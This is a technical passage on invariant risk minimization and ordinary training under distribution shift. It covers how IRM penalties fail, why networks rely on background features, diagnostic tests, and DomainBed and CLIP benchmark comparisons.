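Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show exactly how many training environments IRM needs in a simple classification problem. Some features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The other $d_e$ features, called environmental, are normally distributed with means that depend on both the label and the environment. If the inputs are a linear mixture of all these features, the IRM solution uses the environmental features when there are $d_e$ or fewer training environments. With more than $d_e$, it ignores them except in some degenerate cases.

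An example with two environmental features, $A$ and $B$, shows why. Each feature has variance 1 given the label, "yes" and "no" are equally common, and each feature's average for "no" is the negative of its average for "yes".

| Site | Average $A$ for "yes" | Average $B$ for "yes" | Average of $2A + B$ for "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deployment | −1 | −1 | −3 |

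Neither feature is stable, but $2A + B$ has the same distribution given the label at both training sites, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. A classifier based on it is wrong in 1.3% of training cases and 91% of deployment cases. If the stable features give an error of, say, 16%, IRM selects $2A + B$ over them. Adding the deployment site to training would rule out every combination of $A$ and $B$, because there would be three sites for two features. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, so ruling out every combination of them could require thousands of sites, which few projects have.

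For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features near the training environments and matches ERM everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, it can differ from a predictor that always uses only the stable features on fewer than three training inputs in 100 trillion, too few to show up in any realistic dataset. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly all inputs. If the environmental features' link to the label is also sufficiently reversed there, it gets almost every answer wrong.

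This proves that such a predictor exists and has a tiny penalty, but not that training would find it. The construction also relies on deployment inputs far from the training data, so the failure is partly due to poor coverage.

### When the penalty accepts the wrong rule

The practical penalty enforces a weaker condition than the full IRM constraint. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that training with this penalty can therefore do worse than ERM. Their example assumes unlimited data, a label of 1 or −1, and two inputs that copy the label with errors. $X_1$ is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. $X_2$ is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, and 90% of the time in deployment.

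| Method | Prediction at $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = 1$ | Prediction at $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ | Loss in training | Loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, penalty at zero | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The loss is half the squared error, and the predictions for $X_1 = -1$ mirror those in the table. The rule with zero penalty depends on $X_2$ more than ERM's rule does. When the inputs agree, its prediction is slightly too high in both training environments, where the average labels are 0.95 and 0.93. When they disagree, its prediction is too low, since the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. These errors cancel exactly in the slope, so the penalty is zero.

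Adding more environments doesn't necessarily help. Kamath and colleagues prove that if $X_2$ is wrong less than 28% of the time in each environment, the penalty selects the same rule however many environments there are. It selects the stable rule only if $X_2$'s average error rate in training is between about 29% and 71%, a range in which $X_2$ is not very useful.

The full IRM constraint can also fail. In another example, two inputs each have a stable relation to the label, but one varies less in some environments and is less useful there. IRM chooses whichever input gives the lower training risk, and that input may do worse in deployment.

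Sampling noise can also cause problems for IRM. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM would learn the stable rule and changed their error rates by at most half a percentage point, as chance might in a finite sample. After this change, the only rule they found with exactly zero penalty predicted zero for every input. IRM can tolerate such noise with a moderate penalty weight, but they know of no principled way to choose that weight.

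Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, later proved that the solution of the original two-level problem minimises the worst-case risk under certain conditions on the training distributions and the dimension of the feature space. Their result supports the full constraint, but the penalty still differs from that constraint.

### Does a larger shift help ordinary training?

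Zheng and Teng (2026) are more hopeful about ERM. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, they argue that the more the training environments differ, the closer ERM comes to the stable rule. Their proposition about when ERM finds this rule needs to be treated separately from their wider claim about the size of the shift.

According to the proposition, ERM finds the stable rule for linear problems in which the causal relation between inputs and label is the same everywhere. The proof replaces the label's distribution given its causes with its distribution given all the inputs. The two distributions are equal only if the other inputs add no information about the label once its causes are known, so the inputs cannot include an effect of the label, such as the dose of medicine. With that restriction, the proposition is a linear case of the guarantee for a shared $m(x)$.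 It holds even with a single environment, so it does not depend on shift.

The wider claim starts from a linear example similar to the toxin one. The label is $\gamma z_1$ plus noise of variance $b$, and the spurious feature $z_2$ is the label plus noise of variance $c$. The best weight on $z_2$ is $b/(b+c)$. Zheng and Teng hold $b$ fixed, let $c$ grow from one environment to the next, and observe that the weight falls. They attribute this to the growing differences between environments, but the weight depends on how noisy $z_2$ is, not on how much the environments differ. When data from the environments are pooled in equal shares, $c$ is the average noise variance. The next table sets $b = 1$.

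| $c$ in the two environments | Shift between them | Pooled weight on $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | None | 0.50 |
| 100 and 100 | None | 0.01 |
| 0.01 and 1 | Hundredfold | 0.66 |
| 1 and 100 | Hundredfold | 0.02 |

Zheng and Teng measure shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here depends only on the ratio of the two variances. The last two rows therefore have the same shift, but ERM relies heavily on the spurious feature in one and hardly at all in the other. The variance of $z_1$ doesn't enter the formula, so shifting it has no effect.

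Their experiments with coloured digits have the same problem. Colour disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in the first training environment and in either 20% or 50% in the second. Moving from 20% to 50% raised ERM's accuracy in the reversed test environment from 28.3% to 49.5%, but because it weakened the average link between colour and label, not because the environments differed more. Pooling equal amounts of data with disagreement rates of 10% and 50% gives the same distribution as two identical environments at 30%, so ERM would do equally well, on average, with no shift between the training environments.

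Zheng and Teng also give a general theorem, but its proof uses a lower bound on error as if it were an upper bound. The theorem is meant to hold for any predictor, so with 1,001 environments and the largest shift it allows, it would imply that a predictor that is always wrong has substantial error in at most about 4% of environments.

A large shift can still help IRM, which compares environments. In the same experiments, IRM's accuracy rose from 15.2% to 57.4% when the gap widened. The low initial accuracy is consistent with Ahuja and colleagues' results, since Zheng and Teng trained on only about 6,000 digits.

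### Choosing a remedy

If knowledge of the data or the earlier tests suggest that the conditional expectation changes, removing the feature responsible is usually the easiest thing to try. In the toxin example, ordinary training finds the stable rule once the dose is dropped and only $X_1$ remains. Zheng and Teng's ERM models trained on greyscale digits reached 64.5% in the reversed environment, more than any method they trained on coloured digits. For medical records, a sensible start is to remove anything that staff recorded after the outcome or in response to it. But removing a cause can make matters worse, as it did when two hospitals dropped age, so the tests are worth repeating afterwards.

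If nobody can isolate the feature, as is common with images, data from new environments may help. Ordinary training benefits most from environments where the suspected feature barely predicts the label. In the toxin example, if the equal-dose hospital supplies a third of the training data, the pooled linear rule becomes (0.70, 0.54) and its risk at such a hospital falls from 6.04 to 4.36, close to the minimum of 4. For IRM, the new environments should differ from the existing ones in how the feature relates to the label, so even ten near-copies of an existing site would add little.

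Labels from the deployment site are the best option when the model will be used at only one site and that site's practices are steady. The goal is then the best rule for that site, which may use features that are unstable elsewhere. At a hospital with the usual dosing and $s^2 = 4$, the stable rule has a risk of 4, while the site's best rule has a risk of 0.80. Fitting the two coefficients to 50 local patients would give an expected risk of about 0.83. A model with many more parameters would need more labels, and the fit would become unreliable if doctors changed how they prescribe.

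IRM suits someone who can't identify the unstable features, has no deployment labels, and must serve sites that may differ sharply from the training ones. It is most likely to help when there are many thousands of examples, the environments overlap in their inputs, and the link between the unstable features and the label varies widely across environments. With two similar sites and a few thousand examples, the theory and experiments give little reason to expect it to beat ordinary training.

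## Diagnosing reliance on irrelevant features when data are limited

Pictures that people label by eye are a favourable case for ordinary training, yet trained networks often recognise cows by the grass rather than by their shape. Arjovsky reasons that another condition of the guarantee must fail, and suspects that there is usually too little data for the size of the model. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many solutions fit the data perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the network learns.

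Even when the training inputs cover the deployment inputs, a network can rely on the background for four reasons:

- The training data contain few unusual combinations, such as cows on sand.
- The model is too small or too strongly regularised.
- Training stops too early.
- Among the solutions that fit the data, the training procedure prefers one that uses the background.

These problems often occur together but need different remedies. A larger network, for example, can fix a lack of capacity but can also memorise the unusual examples more easily.

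### Too little capacity

Let the label be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Suppose a shape feature always equals the label, and a background feature, also 1 or −1, agrees with the label in 90% of pictures. With unlimited data, least squares gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 0.

With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, the weights are 0.81 and 0.14 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and 0.40 and 0.24 at $\lambda = 1$. Splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the penalty, so the model uses the background even though it adds no information. More data would not change these weights. Arjovsky makes the same point about regularised models in general.

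### Why the largest margin can use the background

The opposite problem arises when a model can fit every training example. For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, the *margin* is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. If some linear classifier separates the two classes, gradient descent on the cross-entropy gradually approaches the one with the largest margin, a result that several of the papers below take from Soudry and colleagues. This classifier solves

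$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i.$$

Suppose first that shape is always 1 or −1, and background is 2 or −2. Cows on grass require $w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1$, and cows on sand require $w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are $(1, 0)$. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) observe in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the largest-margin classifier ignores the background in such a case, however rare the cows on sand are.

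In real pictures, some animals are easier to recognise than others. Suppose the shape score always has the right sign, but its size ranges from 1 for a poor view to 5 for a clear one. Among thousands of pictures with the usual background, some will have scores of size 1. If only a few pictures have the unusual background, they may all happen to be clear.

| Lowest shape score with an unusual background | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Output for a poorly seen cow on sand |
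|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the classifier fits all the training data but labels a hard-to-recognise cow on sand as a camel. Its margin is 2, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses only shape. The conditional expectation is the same in every environment, and hard-to-recognise cows on sand can occur in training, but none happened to be in the sample. Collecting more of the unusual pictures makes the sample more likely to include some that are hard to recognise, and the weight on the background then falls.

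Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest shape-only classifier that fits all the examples, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that fits the unusual ones. If background is 1 or −1 and has weight $s$, it lowers the score of every unusual example by $s$. The rest of the classifier must make up for this, so its norm is at least $(1+s)\|w_{\text{min}}\|$. The norm of the largest-margin solution cannot exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, which gives

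$$s \le \frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\text{min}}\|} - 1.$$

On handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to fit the data grows with the number of examples. A small group of unusual examples therefore needs a smaller norm than the whole dataset, so a classifier can reduce its norm by relying on the background for the other examples. It would have no such advantage if the unusual examples were as hard to fit as the whole dataset.

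The skewed feature does not have to predict the label. In one of their experiments, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and the rest had a green one, regardless of the animal. Tinting all the test pictures green reduced a network's accuracy by at least about 20 percentage points. They trace this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

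### Stopping before the background drops out

Even when the largest-margin classifier ignores the background, training may stop long before reaching that classifier. Suppose shape and background each equal 1 or −1 and agree in 90% of examples. At the start, every example has about the same loss, so the examples in which the two agree dominate the gradient and increase the weight on background.

Under the exponential loss, $e^{-y\,(w \cdot x)}$, and with very small steps, the weight on background settles at $\tfrac12\ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.1$. The weight on shape keeps growing, but only as $\ln(0.6t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The weight on background falls to a tenth of the weight on shape when $t$ is about 100,000, and to a twentieth when $t$ is about 6 billion. If the two features agreed only half the time, the weight on background would stay at zero.

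In this example the classifier still gets all four combinations right, but a sufficiently strong background in deployment would overturn its predictions.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with the added feature matching the label and one with it reversed, and then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it cannot change the largest-margin solution, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the added feature.

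### Memorising the exceptions

A model can rely on the wrong feature even when it has fewer parameters than examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input equalled the label. Another was ten times larger and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but 10% of test examples. The other 298 were random noise.

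The classifier labelled every training example correctly, but under 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the large input agreed with the label, and on about 30% of the exceptions. It had learned to rely on the large input and used the noise to memorise the exceptions in the training data.

Memorising is cheap when there are many noise inputs. Suppose the classifier weights the noise by the sum of the exceptions' own noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. With $d$ inputs, this raises the score of each exception in proportion to $d$, but it changes the other examples' scores only by random amounts that grow like $\sqrt{d}$. Puli and colleagues prove that the largest-margin classifier then depends more on the large input than on the perfect one, with high probability, if that input is large enough, the number of exceptions $k$ is below a tenth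 of the sample size $n$, and

$$d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n)$$

for some constant $C_1$. Its accuracy on new exceptions is no better than guessing. If $d$ stays fixed while the data grow, $k$ grows too and the condition eventually fails, so this is a finite-data problem.

Neural networks show a similar pattern. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two image collections in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blonde hair, and few of the blonde people are men. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. A *group* is a combination of label and gender in CelebA, or of label and background in Waterbirds, and the *worst-group error* is the highest error in any group. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the training loss so that every group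 counted equally.

| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

The large models had no training errors and made fewer errors on average than the small ones. Discarding examples worked better than weighting them. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, they kept only 3.4% of the CelebA data, but a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small weighted model's.

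Their theorem explains the pattern for a different kind of problem, in which the useful feature is noisy, so the conditional expectation also depends on the spurious feature and changes between environments. The theorem of Puli and colleagues does apply under covariate shift.

### Weights that fade

Importance weights lose their effect for the same reason duplication does. In the first row of the cow table, the hardest usual picture and the hardest unusual one determine the largest-margin classifier. Multiplying the loss on unusual pictures by 100 does not change which pictures these are. But discarding usual pictures can change the classifier. If all the remaining usual pictures had scores of at least 4, the classifier's weights would be $(0.25, 0)$.

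Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of pictures classified as dogs. The same happened with a language model they trained to recognise paraphrases. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of this result.

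Penalising large network weights restored some of the effect of importance weighting, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. Dropout, which switches off random units, did not. The correction then depends on the strength of the regularisation as well as on the density ratio, so theoretically correct importance weights no longer guarantee the intended correction.

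### Penalties that vanish

The IRM penalty has a similar weakness. Under squared error, a network that reproduces every training label exactly has zero slope on each example, and so in each environment, whatever features it uses. The penalty is then zero whether the network relies on shape or on background.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, but the slopes become tiny. If $u = y f(x)$ is the output multiplied by the label, the slope on one example is

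$$-\frac{u}{1 + e^{u}}.$$

Scaled to norm 10, the largest-margin rule in the first row of the cow table has weights $(8, 6)$, and the shape-only rule has weights $(10, 0)$.

| Rule | Lowest $u$ in training | Size of the slope on that example |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 20 | 0.00000004 |
| Shape only | 10 | 0.00045 |

The penalty here slightly favours the rule that uses the background. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers on separable data. If the size of the weights is also penalised, IRM approaches the largest-margin classifier for the pooled data as the weight penalty shrinks to zero.

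They also prove a broader result about *interpolation*, or fitting every training example. In their model, the inputs contain a stable signal, a spurious signal whose strength varies between two environments, and noise in many dimensions. For some problems in this model, any method that always separates the training data by a given margin has a worst-case error of at least one half, with probability at least 99%. A rule based only on the stable signal also separates the data, but no method can reliably distinguish it from the other rules that do. The conditional expectation changes in this model, so IRM is supposed to help with these problems.

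In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRM and similar methods did better than ERM when there were few inputs. As the number of inputs grew, all the methods began to fit the training data perfectly, and IRM's accuracy became almost identical to ERM's.

Wald and colleagues avoid the problem by training in two stages. They fit a separate classifier to each environment using half the data, then use the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. The second stage chooses only two numbers, so it can't memorise the examples used to test invariance.

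### Results from 2026

Newer work has not produced a general fix. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared methods on pretrained networks. Two of their tests used synthetic pictures of dogs in which background is a misleading cue to breed. On the harder one, worst-group accuracy was 55% for ERM and 35% for IRM. On the easier one, it was 84% for ERM and 86% for IRM. On Waterbirds, IRM reached 84% and ERM 24%, but ERM was trained on examples drawn at random and IRM on examples drawn equally from each environment, so the gap may come from the sampling rather than the IRM penalty.

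The paper's own method trains a second network to recognise the background and penalises the main network for using the same parts of the picture. It reached 66% on the hard dog test. The method requires background labels, and it is harder to separate features such as colour, which cover the same pixels as the object.

*Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cancelling of slopes within an environment, which earlier let the IRM penalty accept the wrong rule. The method gives more weight to difficult examples within each environment and uses these weights in both the loss and the penalty. In the paper's hardest simulation, where the conditional expectation changes, worst-group accuracy was 68%, compared with 61% when only the loss used the weights. If a network already fits every example confidently,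 the penalty would stay near zero even with reweighting, because a weighted average of slopes near zero is also near zero.

### Three tests, in order

If the conditional expectation appears stable and the training inputs cover deployment, three tests help to find the cause. The cheapest comes first.

| Test | Result | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curves by group | High training error in the rare group | Too little capacity or training | Larger model, weaker regularisation, longer training |
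| | Low training error, high held-out error that falls with more rare examples | Memorised exceptions | More examples from that group |
| | Held-out error stays high as the group grows | Changing conditional expectation, or inputs that say too little | Repeat the invariance tests |
| Swapping the feature | Predictions change | Reliance on that feature | Retrain the last layer |
| | Predictions stay the same | Another difference between the groups | Inspect the errors |
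| Retraining the last layer | Rare group improves | Useful features with the wrong weights | Keep the new layer |
| | Rare group does not improve | Missing features, or too few balanced examples | Better pretraining or more varied data |

The learning curves should show training and held-out error for each group as the number of rare examples increases. Overall accuracy can hide the problem, since the rarest group in Waterbirds has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. The held-out set also needs enough rare examples. With 250, a measured error rate of 20% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way.

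The curve may fall too slowly to be useful. In a linear example from Arjovsky, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the useful feature. If there are many kinds of input, most of them rare, the amount could grow exponentially.

If no additional rare examples are available, adjusting the learning rate and regularisation is a good start. For ERM on CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between settings. Discarding common examples is another option, though the model may overfit if few examples remain.

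Puli and colleagues also tested losses that discourage very large margins. The simplest adds $\lambda f(x)^2$ to the cross-entropy. A model that relies on a shortcut has larger margins on examples that agree with the shortcut than on the exceptions, so pushing the margins towards one value reduces this reliance. With settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data, this loss raised worst-group accuracy from 73% to 81% on CelebA and from 71% to 81% on Waterbirds, averaged over two runs.

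The swap test places the same animal on a different background and compares the predictions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran a related test on Waterbirds by replacing the background with plain grey.

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, normal pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
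|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks had learned to recognise the birds almost equally well in all three cases, but a misleading background could override what they had learned. A real background is a safer replacement than a blank one, because a network may treat the blank area as a cue. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a picture containing a digit and another object. Blanking out the digit leaves a space that may look more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels.

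A changed prediction is not always a mistake, since the correct probability can depend on the background when the shape is unclear.

The last test is to keep the network's features fixed and fit a new final layer, which amounts to logistic regression, on data with equal numbers of examples from every group. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this works much better with examples not used to train the network than with reused training examples, probably because the network has already memorised the exceptions in its training data.

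One test used pictures that join a simple digit to a second object that determines the label. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the network got at least one of the mismatched groups entirely wrong. A new final layer could still recover the second object with high accuracy if it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training pictures, a new final layer could recover all three kinds of object.

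Retraining a model's last layer does not always stop it from relying on irrelevant features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Balancing the groups also selects examples by label, so it changes the conditional expectation of the label given the picture, unless the picture determines the label. Suppose the original data contain 50 waterbirds and 3,000 landbirds over land, and an unclear picture taken over land has a 5% chance of showing a waterbird. In balanced data, the same picture has a 76% chance. Anyone who needs probabilities should therefore correct the new layer's output for the change in group sizes.

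## Testing the choice on held-out environments

Someone with labelled data from several environments can compare ERM with an invariance method by holding out some environments, training both methods on the rest and measuring their errors on the held-out ones. Since 2020, such comparisons have ended in a near tie on most image collections. But the result depends on how one tunes the methods, and a tie does not by itself show that the environments share $m(x)$.

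### A fair comparison

The test has to use whole environments that were left out of training. Beery and colleagues' neural network made more errors on camera-trap pictures from new sites, and a random split of the pooled pictures would have hidden those extra errors.

Suppose five hospitals supply records. A fair comparison then has these steps:

1. Hold out one hospital, train on the other four, and repeat until each hospital has served as the test.
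2. Give both methods the same network, the same pretraining and the same way of sampling examples.
3. Try the same number of settings for each method, and include a penalty weight of zero for the invariance method.
4. Decide before training which data will select the settings.
5. Repeat everything with new random seeds, including the search for settings.

With 20 settings and three repeats, this takes 300 training runs per method.

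Unequal sampling can make a large difference between IRM and ERM hard to interpret, as in the Waterbirds test by Medina and colleagues. The same problem affects their test on coloured digits, where IRM averaged 65% accuracy and ERM averaged 33%.

The number of settings tried for each method matters because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose every setting is equally good, and measured accuracy varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the best of 5 settings then scores 2.3 points above its true accuracy, and the best of 20 scores 3.7 points above. Reporting those scores makes a method with 20 settings look 1.4 points better than one with 5. Scoring the chosen model on fresh data removes this bias.

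Repeating training with different random seeds measures how much a result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on the hospital. Suppose IRM's accuracy minus ERM's is +3, +2, −6, +1 and +2 points at the five hospitals. The average is +0.4, with a standard error across hospitals of about 1.6, even if the error calculated from seeds alone is 0.2. The standard error across hospitals is only a rough guide, because the five training sets overlap. IRM is also 6 points worse at one hospital, which the average doesn't show and which matters most to someone concerned about the worst case.

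### DomainBed

The best-known comparison of this kind is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which used the DomainBed software testbed to train 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven image collections. Two collections contain handwritten digits, either coloured or rotated. The others are VLCS, which combines four photograph collections; PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches; OfficeHome, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles; Terra Incognita, which uses Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images; and DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and held-out environment, and ran the whole study three times. ERM's average accuracy was 67.0% and IRM's was 66.0%.

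Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) repeated the study for the final version of the paper, with 14 methods and 58,000 models. The table gives the average accuracy in held-out environments when the settings were chosen using validation data from the training environments. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, had the highest average.

| Collection | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
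|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Rotated digits | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.8% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 86.2% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 64.3% | 68.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Average | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% |

Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet, where its results also varied a lot between repeats. On the other six datasets, the averages of ERM and IRM differ by only about a quarter of a point.

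Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. But their own results include one exception, leave-one-environment-out validation, under which CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a difference of 1.8 points. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, but they ran only three repeats, so the test had little power. On Terra Incognita, a gap between ERM and IRM of less than about 5 points would not have been significant.

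The choice of network made more difference than the choice of method. On the five collections other than the digits, replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by about 5 points. Some earlier papers had compared a new method on one network with ERM on another. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), which builds a similar benchmark for data that combine several types of input, attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to such inconsistencies.

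### Selecting on the test environment

DomainBed compares three ways to select the settings. One uses a validation split from the training environments. Another leaves out each training environment in turn and validates on it. The third uses labelled data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this third method an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

| Data that select the settings | Coloured digits: ERM | Coloured digits: IRM | All seven: ERM | All seven: IRM |
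|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation split of training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Each training environment in turn | 36.7% | 40.3% | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Test environment | 57.8% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 66.9% |

On the coloured digits, IRM's lead grows from half a point to 10 points when settings are chosen by accuracy in the test environment rather than the training environments. The clearest case is the held-out environment where the link between colour and label reverses. A model that follows colour is right in about 85% of training cases but only 10% of test cases. A model that follows shape is right in 75% of training cases, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. Validation on the training environments therefore favours settings that let the model use colour, while validation on the test environment favours settings that lead it to use shape.

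Leaving out one training environment doesn't solve this. The colour rule still has the higher average accuracy, 85% to 75%. With only two training environments, IRM also has to train on a single one, so its penalty can't measure differences between environments.

The selection rule changed the overall ranking in the 2020 version. ERM led by a point when models were selected using validation data from the training environments, but IRM led by 69.2% to 68.9% when they were selected using the test environment. IRM's lead came from the coloured digits. On the other six collections, ERM averaged about 71% and IRM 69%.

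Under covariate shift, the selection rule should matter less because $m(x)$ has the lowest risk in every environment. For ERM on VLCS, accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point across the three rules. On Terra Incognita, it ranged from 41% to 53%, which suggests that another condition, such as coverage, fails there.

Selecting a model using deployment labels is reasonable if those labels will be available in practice. ERM should then use the same labels for tuning, and the final scores should come from a separate set. Adding the labels to the training data may work better than using them for selection, so it is worth testing too.

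### Results with large pretrained models

In recent evaluations, invariance methods have less room to improve on ERM on the older collections. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its own method is more accurate than ERM on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome when the pretrained network stays frozen. But when the whole network was trained and the PACS photographs were held out, ERM reached 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and the new method 95.0%. This is an easy test because the photographs resemble those used for pretraining.

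CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, can classify pictures by matching them to class names, without any training on the benchmark. The next table compares its scores with those of ERM in the 2021 DomainBed study. The CLIP scores for the first three collections come from *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (2025), and the score for the last comes from *SHED* (2026).

| Collection | ERM in DomainBed | CLIP without further training |
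|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 33.4% |

Ordinary training on CLIP's features does even better on PACS. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a linear classifier trained by ERM averaged between 95.0% and 98.6%, depending on the size of the CLIP model. An invariance penalty could add at most 1.4 points to the best of these results. With the smallest model, accuracy ranged from 87% to nearly 100% across the four held-out styles, so the average still hides a weak environment.

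These high scores may not measure performance in unseen environments. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that CLIP's pretraining data may have included the benchmark pictures. Even without exact copies, the held-out PACS sketches are not a new environment for a model trained on millions of sketches. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the visual styles in CLIP's training data and found that more diverse styles improved generalisation, although the model still failed on some styles. Pretraining seems to help partly by covering a wider range of inputs, which would also explain why CLIP does poorly on camera-trap pictures.

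Further training on the benchmark can raise average accuracy but lower it at one site. In *SHED*'s comparison, CoOp, which learns the wording of CLIP's text prompts, raised average accuracy on Terra Incognita from 33% to 47%, but accuracy at one of the four sites fell from 51% to 41%.

### Why ERM and IRM tie

Ahuja and colleagues offer two explanations for ERM's good results in DomainBed. The first is that human labelling is consistent, which keeps the datasets close to covariate shift. The second is that the environments' features lack overlap.

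The scores fit the labelling explanation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the coloured digits are the only dataset in which the environment affects the true relation between image and label. They are also the only dataset on which IRM clearly outperformed ERM, and it did so only when the settings were chosen using data from the test environment.

But the scores fit the overlap explanation equally well. The coloured-digit environments share the same shapes and the same two colours, so they also overlap far more than photographs and cartoons do. DomainBed cannot separate the two explanations because it has no collection where the label rule changes and the environments barely overlap. On such a collection, IRM could still beat ERM if human labelling fully explained the ties, but not if lack of overlap did.

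Other evidence favours the labelling explanation. In Ahuja and colleagues' covariate-shift digits, the features overlap fully across environments, yet neither method clearly won, so a shared conditional expectation is enough to produce a tie. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* scored how unfamiliar each environment's pictures were relative to another's and found that environments in the same benchmark were not well separated. This counts against the overlap explanation, although low unfamiliarity scores don't guarantee that the features overlap.

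ERM and IRM can tie even when neither explanation holds. With validation on the training environments, they also tied on the coloured digits, where the label rule changes and the environments overlap. A tie can also occur because the network fits every training example and the penalty vanishes, or because pretraining has left little to improve. A tie is therefore a good reason to use the simpler method, but weak evidence that the environments share $m(x)$.

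The benchmark also gives little information about problems unlike its own. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* describes a later benchmark, NICO++, whose measurements showed that earlier collections covered only a narrow range of changes in the inputs and the label rule.

### Splitting a rise in error

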